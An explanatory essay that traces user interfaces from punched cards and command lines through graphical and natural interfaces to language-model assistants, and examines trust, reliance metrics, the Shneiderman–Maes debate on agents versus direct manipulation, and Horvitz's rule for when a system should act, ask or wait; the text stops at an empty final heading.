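# From Graphical Interfaces to AI Assistants: How Interface Design Shapes Reliance on Machines

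## What are graphical, linguistic and natural interfaces, and what counts as relying on a machine?

A user interface is the part of a computer system that people use to give it instructions and see what it has done. The instructions may be typed commands, clicks on icons and menus, or sentences in ordinary language. Sentences have become much more common with AI assistants, which answer requests or carry out tasks for a user. Most assistants today run on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to language with language. The interface affects how much users have to know beforehand and how much of the machine's work they can watch, so it may also affect how readily they go along with the machine's mistakes.

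### One task in five interfaces

Suppose someone wants to find and delete last year's duplicate photographs.

A command-line interface takes typed commands in a fixed syntax. To delete duplicate photographs, the user has to know which folder holds them, which command lists files by date and which one computes a checksum, a short string of characters that is the same for files with identical contents. The user then compares the checksums and types a delete command with the name of each surplus file. The screen shows only text, and on many systems it shows nothing after a successful deletion. The user chooses every step, and a mistyped file name can delete the wrong pictures, with no easy way to recover them.

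A graphical interface (GUI) consists of visible objects such as icons, menus and windows, which the user selects and moves. To delete last year's duplicate photos, the user opens the photo folder, sorts it by date, scrolls to last year, looks for matching thumbnails and drags the extra ones to the bin. The user doesn't have to remember commands, because the menus list the available actions. The user also sees each picture before deleting it and can restore it from the bin. Designers call this direct manipulation, which means working on visible objects through quick, reversible actions whose effects show immediately. The user chooses the steps, but from a set the designer provided. If the program has its own "duplicates" album, the designer has also decided what counts as a duplicate.

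A linguistic interface (LUI) takes instructions in ordinary written or spoken language. A user can write "delete last year's duplicate photos" without knowing anything about folders or checksums. But "last year" may mean the previous calendar year or the past twelve months, two shots of the same scene taken a second apart may or may not count as duplicates, and the user hasn't said which copy to keep. The system has to fill these gaps and choose the steps, and the user may see only a message that 140 photos were deleted.

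A conversational interface is a linguistic interface in which the machine answers in language and the user can follow up. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, make the same distinction for health information between systems that resolve a single query and conversational search, which keeps earlier turns in memory. In the photograph example, the assistant might give the number of pairs and ask whether to keep the larger file of each. The user can reply that edited versions should stay, or ask to see the doubtful pairs first. This gives users a say in the steps, but they will mention edited versions only if they think of them, and they see only as much of the collection as the replies describe or display.

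A natural interface (NUI) uses speech, touch or gesture, and its designers intend it to feel effortless. On a phone, the user might delete each duplicate photo by flicking it off the screen. An interface called "natural" can still be hard to use, since users must learn, for example, that an upward flick deletes a photo and a sideways flick shows the next one. A user who flicks still looks at the photos and chooses the steps, much as in a graphical interface, but if the user speaks the request instead, the system chooses the steps.

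These categories overlap, as the spoken request suggests. A chat window is itself graphical, with a text box, a scroll bar and often buttons. This overlap complicates experiments that compare "conversational" with "graphical" designs. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied explainable AI (XAI), meaning methods that show why a system gave a particular answer. Participants judged loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some could look up five kinds of explanation under the tabs of a dashboard, and others got the same five kinds in a chat. In the basic version of the chat, participants clicked buttons and picked from drop-down menus instead of writing their own questions, and a rule-based program supplied the replies. Only a later version, which ran on the language model GPT-4, accepted free text. A difference between dashboard and chat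 could therefore come from the turn-taking, the freedom to ask anything or the wording of the replies.

### Trust, credibility and reliance

"I trust this program" can describe a feeling about the program, a belief in something it has just displayed, or a habit of following its suggestions. Research on automation distinguishes between these. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later work still uses, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or actions.

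Earlier authors had used "trust" to mean expectations, a willingness to take a risk, and even the vulnerability that results from taking one. Lee and See separated these meanings using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. They wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who may follow an adviser's recommendation without trusting the adviser, because it still looks like the best option, or may trust the adviser but turn down a particular recommendation.

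Credibility is a judgement about whether a particular message is believable. A user who thinks little of the photo assistant may still find it credible that two pictures are identical, since the thumbnails look alike. False statements can be credible too, so researchers also look at discernment, the difference between how credible a person finds true and false information.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied the standard terms for faulty reliance. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If an alarm goes off wrongly in one check out of a hundred and the fault occurs once in a thousand checks, operators will hear about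 ten false alarms for every real one and may well start ignoring them. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without considering what work this leaves for the human. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take over while the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. When a machine gives advice, overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself.

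More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself. Lee and See wanted designers to aim for calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little can lead to disuse. They added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in ability. Someone who trusts a program that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. The photo assistant may be excellent at spotting exact copies and poor at guessing which of two portraits the family would want to keep. A user whose single overall level of trust matches the assistant's average performance will then rely on it too much for the portraits and too little for the copies.

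### Deciding, seeing the advice and deciding again

An average cannot show errors of that kind, so researchers count reliance case by case. In the usual experiment, the participant decides alone, sees the machine's advice and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, had participants judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, showed them a program's verdict and let them change their answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same procedure to advice from language models. Without the first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether a person took the advice or already agreed with it.

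*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with logic questions, sets out the most common measures:

- Agreement fraction: final decisions that match the advice, divided by all decisions.
- Switch fraction: decisions in which the person switched to the machine's answer, divided by all decisions in which the two disagreed at first.
- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
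- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

The two relative measures come from Schemmer and colleagues.

Suppose now that the photo assistant only advises. Anna, Ben and Carla each look at the same ten pairs of pictures and decide whether the pictures in each pair are copies. Working alone, all three give the same first answers and get six right. The assistant gets seven right. User and assistant are both right on four pairs and both wrong on one. They disagree on the other five, where the assistant is right three times and the user twice.

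None of the three changes an answer that the assistant has confirmed. Anna switches on the three pairs where the assistant is right and keeps her own answer on the two where the assistant is wrong. Ben also switches three times, once to a right answer and twice to a wrong one. Carla takes the advice every time.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
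| Switch fraction | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Correct final decisions | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Anna and Ben agree with the assistant equally often and switch equally often. But Anna is more accurate than either she or the assistant would be alone, while Ben is less accurate than he would have been without the advice. Carla has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, so she repeats the assistant's mistakes and is only as accurate as it is. A user who never switched would have a relative AI reliance of 0% and a relative self-reliance of 100%.

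Neither relative measure means much without the other. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would score about 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance, even if they couldn't tell good advice from bad. The hotel-review participants who saw only the verdict came close to this, at 29.6% and 71.9%. They followed right advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and wrong advice in about 28%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it looks more like a general reluctance to change an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* uses a single ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. A value of 1 indicates no discrimination between the two, and this hotel-review group scores roughly 1.05.

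There is some disagreement over how to count cases where the user's initial answer and the assistant's advice are both wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that counts these cases as overreliance if the final answer matches the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them, arguing that it matters, including ethically, whether the advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. However, false confirmation may stop a doubtful user from checking further, and the relative measures cannot capture this effect.

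The procedure has its own weaknesses. *Knowing About Knowing* gave participants batches of six questions, with wrong advice on two. A participant's relative self-reliance in a batch is therefore based on at most two cases, and can't be calculated if the participant's initial answers to both were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this shortage of cases by choosing reviews so that a program with 86% accuracy was right about only half of them, but this made its advice far less reliable than it would be in ordinary use. People who ask an assistant a question at home also seldom write down their own answer first, and doing so may make them more reluctant to change it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, often doing tasks outside their expertise.

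Even so, questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behavior. Schemmer and colleagues showed half of their participants which words in a review had most influenced the program's output. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% in this group and 29.6% in the group without the highlighting, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Average trust in the program was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a closer link, a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. But this accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them.

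## How did computing move from typed commands and icons to assistants that answer in words?

The interfaces in the photograph example came into use over about sixty years, in an untidy order, because researchers were typing English sentences to computers long before any office had a screen full of icons. Each new interface spared users some work, usually by hiding part of the machine or part of the job.

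### From punched cards to typed commands

In the 1950s, most people who used a large computer had no contact with it while it ran. Under this method, called batch processing, they set out the whole job in advance, often on a deck of punched cards, handed it in and collected a printout later, perhaps the next morning. A mistake on one card could ruin the result. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023) writes in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* that users commonly needed several days of corrections to get the result they wanted.

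In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated that a single programming error set a programmer back several hours, if not a full day. Their remedy was time-sharing, in which the computer ran each person's program in turn for a short burst. Ideally, it returned to each program within about a fifth of a second, so that everyone seemed to have the machine to themselves. Their first system served three people at typewriters and ran a fourth job in the background. A user typed the name of a command and then its parameters, separated by vertical strokes. "Listf", for instance, listed the user's files. The typewriter printed WAIT when a command arrived and READY when the computer had carried it out.

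Users could now look at one result before choosing the next step, and they no longer had to foresee every branch of a calculation. They also grew impatient and found delays of even a fraction of a minute "exasperatingly long". They couldn't see what else the machine was doing. With ten people active, each got about a tenth of its speed, so a slow reply might mean a hard calculation, many other users or a program stuck in a loop. Corbató and colleagues therefore wanted the system to show users how much computing their programs had actually done.

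Nielsen dates command-based computing from around 1964, but the MIT group already had experience with its system by May 1962, and the Computer History Museum records a demonstration by the acoustics firm BBN that September. Later command lines often gave less feedback than MIT's typewriters. Unix, an operating system from the 1970s, gave no confirmation after a successful command. Nielsen considers this a serious usability fault because users had to work out the new state themselves before writing the next command.

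### Pointing instead of remembering

Users at a typewriter had to remember the commands and describe what each command should act on, for example by line number. Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute eliminated much of that describing. On 9 December 1968, at a conference in San Francisco, Engelbart operated a computer 30 miles away for 90 minutes, with its display on a large screen above the stage. The demonstration was the first public showing of the mouse, along with hypertext and a video link to colleagues in the laboratory. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's Great Demo* puts the audience at about 2,000, while its page *The Demo* gives about 1,000.

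Engelbart designed for people who would practice, and his users still had to learn a command language in which they gave a verb and then a noun. They could enter commands as chords on a five-key pad. Tweney's *Dec. 9, 1968* describes the system as harder to learn than today's graphical interfaces but remarkably fast for someone who had mastered it.

Xerox had a different user in mind. Its research centre in Palo Alto hired several of Engelbart's people and in 1972 got the first Alto working, a computer with a mouse and a screen that programs could control dot by dot. Xerox built more than a thousand Altos, mostly for its own staff, and drew on them for a commercial office machine, the Star, which it announced in April 1981 at $16,500 with software. *The Xerox Star* (1989), a retrospective by several of the Star's designers, explains that they expected occasional users with no interest in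 computers, so they tried to make the computer as invisible as possible.

A secretary at Xerox had complained that she couldn't keep track of her files, which had names like "memo" and "letter". On the Star, she could leave a memo in a folder or in a corner of the screen and find it again by its location. Six general commands, among them Move, Copy and Delete, worked on every kind of object. Users printed a document by copying it to a picture of a printer and mailed it by moving it to a picture of an out-basket. They picked the object first and the action second, so they could change their minds without canceling anything.

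The Star's designers hid its programs from users. When a user opened a document, the system started the right software without the user having to know about it. This made opening a file with some other program harder than it was on Unix. But the designers tried hard to keep what was happening to the user's work visible. They wanted the screen to show the state of the system at all times, with nothing going on "behind the user's back". They compared using the Star to fetching a book from a library shelf oneself instead of asking someone to fetch it.

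With an assistant that answers in words, people again make requests as they would to another person. This conflicts with a list of what is easy and hard for users, which the Xerox Star's designers published in the magazine Byte (1982). Based on experience rather than experiments, they judged choosing easier than filling in, recognising easier than generating, and working with visible things easier than working with invisible ones. An empty text box is harder to use in all three ways, because users must fill it in with a request they generate themselves, without seeing the options.

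Apple took the desktop to a larger market. Its Lisa computer of 1983 replaced the blank screen and blinking cursor with windows, a menu bar and icons. *Inventing the Lisa User Interface* (Perkins, Keller and Ludolph, 1997) reports that over the preceding four years the team tried an iconic desktop, discarded it and later returned to it. The cheaper Macintosh followed on 24 January 1984. Apple (1984) aimed it at business people, professionals and students. In passages reprinted in MacRumors' *Apple's Macintosh Turns 41 Today* (2025), the company promised that users would no longer have to memorise "numerous and confusing keyboard commands" and could learn to use the machine in only a few hours.

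Most office workers waited longer for graphical interfaces. IBM's personal computers and their imitators kept the command line into the 1990s, according to EBSCO's *Introduction of the Apple Macintosh* (2021). Microsoft released Windows 3.0 in 1990. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, published that year, the interface researcher Bill Buxton was glad that ordinary PCs were at last becoming "fit for human consumption", but complained that each new graphical interface gave him déjà vu, nine years after the Xerox Star.

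### English sentences in very small worlds

By then, programs that accepted ordinary language had existed for years. *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) describes several from the 1960s. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English by matching whole phrases. It could work with "the number of customers Tom gets" but could not connect this with a later question about how many people buy things from Tom. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by turning the user's own phrases into questions. William Woods developed LUNAR between 1967 and 1972 to let geologists ask about the rocks astronauts brought back from the moon. It translated a question such as how many samples contain olivine into a formal query, ran it on NASA's data and printed a number.

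Terry Winograd described his program SHRDLU in his MIT thesis, *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970). The user typed at a teletype while a screen showed a simulated robot arm and a table of toy blocks. When Winograd told it to pick up a big red block that had a green block on top, the program first found a free space and moved the green block there. When he told it to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which of the three he meant. He could define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then ask for one. He could also ask why the arm had made a particular move. SHRDLU kept a record of its goals and subgoals, so it could give the reason, then the reason for that, and so on back to his original request.

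All this worked because the program's world was tiny. Winograd compares "The fish was bought by the cook" with "The fish was bought by the river." The sentences have the same grammar, but people know that rivers don't buy things, so they read the second as saying where the fish was bought. A program needed that knowledge too, and somebody had to write it in. Winograd could supply nearly everything relevant for a table of blocks. He thought that a programmer who wanted a program to handle a newspaper would have to build in all the varied knowledge that a human translator brings to it.

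Companies hoped that natural-language interfaces would be practical for databases because each database covered a limited subject. The systems worked reasonably well in the areas they were built for, but Hendrix and Lewis (1981), in *Transportable Natural-Language Interfaces To Databases*, observed that each new database typically required considerable work from a specially trained professional. In 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted that natural-language interfaces would be a standard option for database users by 1987. IBM withdrew its version in October 1992, and such interfaces were still exotic products when Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995) reviewed the field in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*.

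Their review attributes this to the success of forms and graphical interfaces, and to the fact that users couldn't tell what the language systems could understand. One program, Masque, could list the capitals of the countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering". When a question about salaries failed, some users kept rewording it even though the database held no salaries. Others gave up on questions the system could have answered if they had been phrased differently. With a form or a menu, anything the user can enter gets an answer. Language did have advantages, since "Which department has no programmers?" is easy to type and awkward to express on most forms. But these weren't enough to make people put up with guessing what a system would understand.

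### Apple's film about a talking assistant

In 1987, while these products were struggling, Apple made a five-minute film called *Knowledge Navigator* to show what it hoped computers would become. John Sculley, then its chief executive, wanted it to end his speech at Educom, a conference on computers in education. In the film, a professor prepares a lecture by talking to an assistant in a bow tie on the screen of a folding tablet. The assistant can search research papers, manage the professor's calendar and reach a colleague by video. Sculley later said, in Infostory's *The Knowledge Navigator* (2017), that he had wanted to convince people that creativity in computing was only beginning.

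The film was made without working software. Its makers had six weeks, about $60,000 and a wooden model of the tablet. One of them, Hugh Dubberly, wrote in an account from Dubberly Design Office (2007) that without the talking assistant, the audience would have watched a silent man "pointing mysteriously at a screen". Because the assistant talked partly to help viewers follow the story, the film is weak evidence that talking is the best way for a professor to work. Alan Kay, whose ideas had shaped both the Alto and the film, said of such videos that the main question was whether people wanted to use technology in this way, not whether the technology was probable.

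Elmer-DeWitt (2011) recalls in *intelligent assistant deja vu* that many computer scientists objected to the Knowledge Navigator film because it raised hopes their field might never meet. Much of what it showed did come true, and Dubberly (2024), in *Making Knowledge Navigator*, matches its touch screen to the iPhone of 2007 and its assistant to Siri in 2011 and ChatGPT in 2022. Between the film and these products, Microsoft added an animated Office Assistant to its office software, and in 1997 researchers publicly debated whether software should act for its users at all.

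### "Natural" interfaces and voice assistants

Touch screens and motion sensors brought another promise of effortless computing. In January 2010 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, predicted that people would remember 2010 as the year computing expanded beyond the mouse and keyboard to touch, speech and gesture, an approach known as the "natural user interface". O'Hara, Harper and colleagues write in *On the naturalness of touchless* that Microsoft's Kinect, which let people control a computer by moving their bodies, had a profound effect on the collective imagination.

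The design researcher Don Norman, in *Natural User Interfaces Are Not Natural* (2010), rejected the term "natural" for gestural interfaces. He argued that few gestures are innate, and that even a shake of the head puzzles Western visitors to India. A gesture also leaves no trace, so if the system responds wrongly or not at all, the user has nothing from which to work out why. And a system that relies on gestures alone does not show what it can do. In Norman's view, the strength of graphical interfaces came from menus, which let people see the possible actions and learn by exploring, and had little to do with pictures. He thought designers could fix gestural systems, but only by adding menus, undo and other conventional features.

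Some gestures were so natural that they caused problems. Players of Nintendo's bowling game swung the controller like a ball and let go of it at the moment of release, occasionally breaking the television. Norman acknowledged that graphical interfaces had needed refinement too. In early Xerox systems, a file moved to the printer icon disappeared from the screen, just as it would have disappeared into a folder, and the designers had to rethink this behavior. Norman expected conventions for gestures to develop in the same way and concluded that the new interfaces would be useful without being natural. Later that year he was less patient, and he and Nielsen declared a new "usability crisis". Norman also extended his argument to speech, saying that people would have to learn what to say to a machine just as they learn gestures. He based his argument on examples and design principles, not on experiments.

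The voice assistants of the following years proved him right. Apple built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa in November 2014 on the Echo, a speaker with no screen. These assistants turned speech into text, matched the text to an action their engineers had prepared, such as "set a timer", and picked out details, such as "ten minutes". People could speak to them while cooking or driving, without first finding an app. But the Echo couldn't show a menu, so owners had to learn what it could do by trial and error, much like the database users of the 1980s.

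Most users settled on a few tasks: playing music, setting timers, checking the weather, asking simple factual questions, and switching lights on and off. This was partly because the assistants had a limited range of prepared actions, and probably also because mistakes in most of these tasks do little harm and are easy to notice. Someone who asks for one song and hears another knows at once that the request failed, and doesn't need to trust the assistant much to keep using it.

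### What language models changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its language model had learned grammar and a great deal of general knowledge from text, so it could tell the two sentences apart without anyone writing rules about cooks, rivers and fish. The need for such rules had limited SHRDLU and LUNAR to narrow subjects. Now one program could discuss moon rocks, draft a letter and write a database query, and it accepted almost any phrasing.

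However, the program's limits became harder to see. When Winograd first typed "steeple", SHRDLU stopped and reported that it didn't know the word. Masque rejected the sentence about the Baltic. These refusals annoyed people, but they made it obvious that something had gone wrong. A language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not the facts are right, and Nielsen warned in 2023 that its results were prone to error. Users may have to notice these errors for themselves, which makes overreliance a much more pressing problem than it was with the older systems.

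The need for skill did not disappear at once. Some companies hired "prompt engineers" to find wordings that brought good results. Nielsen compared them to the trained specialists who searched medical and legal databases for other people until Google let anyone search. He advised against counting on a long career in the job. He was more worried about people who write poorly. Based on literacy research, he thought that half the population of rich countries probably could not express themselves well enough to get good results from the chatbots of the time. Speaking helps people who struggle to type, but they still have to put the problem into words.

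### Stating an outcome instead of giving commands

Nielsen argued more broadly that AI had brought the first new kind of user interface in more than sixty years. He grouped command lines with graphical interfaces because in both the user gives one command at a time, checking the result before giving the next. With AI, the user describes a result and leaves the steps to the machine. Nielsen called this "intent-based outcome specification". His example was a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit under two red moons. An illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands to make it, but Microsoft's Bing Image Creator produced four versions from one sentence in a few seconds.

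He also used a car to illustrate the distinction. A driver gives a command by turning a key in the lock, and specifies an outcome by telling the car that it should be unlocked. If the door unlocks when the driver pulls the handle, the driver doesn't have to express any intention.

Users no longer issue wrong commands on the way to the right goal, but Nielsen thought they also lose control, because people who don't know how the machine reached a result find it harder to correct. When he disliked the space suits in his pictures, he could only ask for another round, and the tools of 2023 supported such gradual refinement badly. He doubted that these interfaces could become highly usable without visible things to click on, and expected hybrids that kept many graphical elements. Many assistants have since added buttons, previews and editable documents around the chat.

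But people were telling computers in words what outcome they wanted long before Nielsen's account suggests. Winograd asked SHRDLU to stack both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The program chose a green cube with nothing on top of it, worked out that it had to clear a small pyramid off one of the red blocks, and built the stack. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe Ask, a 1980s system that took requests in English and passed suitable instructions to databases, email and other programs without showing the user how. Even a formal query in SQL, the standard database language, specifies which data the user wants and leaves the machine to determine how to find them.

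These precedents count against the claim that the idea was new in 2023, but they don't make the change small. SHRDLU's user could ask for any arrangement of a few toy blocks and watch the arm build it on the screen. Someone who asks a language model for a contract or a holiday plan draws on a far wider range of abilities and usually sees only the finished text. Outcome specification had existed for half a century where the possible outcomes were few and easy to inspect, and language models extended it to tasks where outcomes are more varied and harder to check.

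Since 2024 assistants have also begun to operate ordinary software. In October of that year Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could use a computer by viewing screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Willison wrote in a blog post that month, *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, that it was fascinating how close the latest demonstrations were coming to Apple's film. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which filled in forms and placed orders on websites. A month later Amazon announced a version of Alexa built on language models. By late 2026 a user can speak or type a request to an assistant and have it use the menus and icons that Xerox and Apple designed for people.

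Giving an agent a long task can resemble batch processing. The user describes the job, goes away and comes back to a result, and a mistake in the description may again go unnoticed until the end. A computer of the 1950s did nothing useful with a faulty deck of cards, so the user at least knew there was a fault. An agent can ask the user about a gap in its instructions, but it can also guess and carry on.

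## Should a computer be a tool the user operates or an assistant that acts for the user?

When an agent guesses what its user wants and carries on, it makes a decision that users of earlier computers made for themselves. Researchers disagreed about whether software should do this long before language models existed. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who wanted people to operate computers themselves, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who wanted people to hand some tasks to software. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from their debates at two conferences that year.

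### Shneiderman's case for direct manipulation

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 to describe programs that were already successful. According to Faraji (2025), in *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development*, Shneiderman's definition includes visible objects and quick, reversible actions. Under this definition, users also point or drag instead of writing commands, and recognise what they can do without learning a syntax. In the debate, Shneiderman added that the screen should show the effects of an action within 100 milliseconds.

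Someone who drags a slider and sees the wrong items vanish can drag it back, so mistakes do little harm and people are willing to explore. They also learn to predict what each action will do. Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He thought people who understand the display and feel in control will take responsibility for what they do with it, and that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines this by making the computer seem responsible instead.

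Shneiderman showed videos of programs built on these ideas. FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity, and users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or too old. Another program plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days they had waited for a treatment plan. Many had waited far longer than the official limit of 25 days. The researchers first took some odd lines of dots for a bug, but they clicked on them and found a group of young people from one county who had all been brought in for drug possession on the same day and given their plans together. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for such a pattern. This is a good argument for user-operated tools when people don't yet know what they are looking for, although such tools depend on someone having put the records in order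 first.

### Maes's case for software agents

Maes defined a software agent as a program that knows its user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts when the user's interests change.

Maes gave three reasons why people would need such agents. Twenty years earlier, a computer had held only what its user put there, and nothing moved unless the user moved it, but the web changed constantly and nobody had organised it. Computers were reaching consumers who couldn't program a video recorder. People also had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people with too much to do eventually have to delegate in other areas of life, and she expected the same with computers.

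One of her group's agents, Letizia, read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out pages the user might like. Another system, Kasbah, which about 200 people had tested, bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell a Kasbah agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and hold out until near the end of a two-month period. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents. Kasbah suited delegation well because the seller set the lowest price, so an agent that negotiated badly could cost the seller only a few dollars.

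Maes answered the objection that a better interface would make agents unnecessary. She said she wouldn't repair her car engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so, because she didn't want to spend her time on it.

### What each of them conceded

Maes began by saying that agents and direct manipulation were complementary. She said no agent could predict every film she might want, so she would still need a good way to look for films herself, and users had to be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman was delighted and contrasted this "new Pattie Maes" with her older text describing agents as living entities with animated faces. Maes answered that the text was about a different project, but agreed that the most successful agents so far had been practically invisible.

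Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He accepted adaptation "below the table", as in a car whose engine adjusts itself to the temperature while the driver just presses the pedal. He praised Firefly, Maes's recommendation service, because its users made choices by clicking and never saw an agent. But hidden adaptation is harder to check in a recommendation service than in an engine. A driver soon notices if the car doesn't accelerate, while someone who reads a list of recommended films can predict what a click on a title will do without knowing which films the program left out.

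Maes admitted that people who delegate a task don't learn to do it, but she didn't mind this as long as an agent, or a mechanic, was always available. She also admitted that delegation means giving up some control, but only over details. She insisted that users must understand their agent and "never feel out of control", although it is easier to make users feel in control than to give them control.

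Neither Maes nor Shneiderman recommended agents for cockpits or medical systems when an audience member asked about them. Maes said she had deliberately chosen tasks where errors would do little harm, since it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman worried that operators who can't predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even if it could have helped them.

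Maes and Shneiderman came closest to a real disagreement over responsibility. Maes thought people should take responsibility for their agents, and saw no special problem here compared with other software. Shneiderman complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. He later described what happened when a man photographed the debate with his autofocus camera, which Maes had cited as a kind of agent. The man pointed it at the stage, but it focused on a poster in the background, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman blamed the photographer, the manufacturer and himself for not explaining the camera.

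Maes suggested that she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they studied different problems. He worked with professionals and well-organised data, while she worked with untrained users and the web. She imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted promising areas while the user kept control of the sliders. Shneiderman ended by asking for experiments with real users and realistic tasks. His videos and her examples showed what such programs could do, but not whether one approach worked better than the other on the same task.

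### Horvitz's rule for acting, waiting and asking

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research called the choice between a tool and an assistant a "false dichotomy", according to *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an assistant for daily planning. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed that the user and the system should both be able to take the next step, and gave a method for deciding when the system should.

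His example was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, it waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week, because Horvitz preferred a system that does less but does it correctly.

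The photo assistant can illustrate the method. Suppose it notices a user deleting duplicates one at a time and could delete the rest. Let p be the probability that the user wants this. There are four possible outcomes, since the assistant can act or wait and the user may or may not want the deletion. Each has a utility U, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utilities are:

Acting: p × U(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(act, unwanted)

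Waiting: p × U(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × U(wait, unwanted)

Only the differences between them matter. Let b be the gain from acting when the user wants the deletion, U(act, wanted) − U(wait, wanted). Let a be the loss from acting when the user doesn't, U(wait, unwanted) − U(act, unwanted). Acting is then better than waiting when

p × b > (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to p > a/(a + b).

If a wrong deletion loses the user 1 unit of value and a right one gains them 0.6, the assistant should delete the photos only when it is more than 62.5% sure that doing so is right (1/1.6 = 0.625). At 50%, it should wait, because the expected loss is 0.5 and the expected gain only 0.3. If it instead moves the photos to a bin from which the user can easily restore them, a mistake might lose the user only 0.3. The threshold then drops to 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, so at 50% the assistant should act. Shneiderman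 wanted reversible actions for the user's sake, but they also let an assistant act when it is less certain.

Horvitz added the option of asking. Suppose a question takes attention worth 0.1 to the user, whatever the answer, and a "yes" leads to the full gain of 0.6. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, asking is better than waiting when 0.6 × p is more than 0.1, or when p is above about 0.17. Acting is better than asking only when the expected loss from a wrong action, (1 − p) × a, is less than 0.1.

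| | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion (a = 1) | p below 0.17 | p from 0.17 to 0.90 | p above 0.90 |
| Move to the bin (a = 0.3) | p below 0.17 | p from 0.17 to 0.67 | p above 0.67 |

The thresholds should shift with the situation. An unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the system should be surer before it opens one. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. Users could set the thresholds themselves.

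### What the rule leaves out

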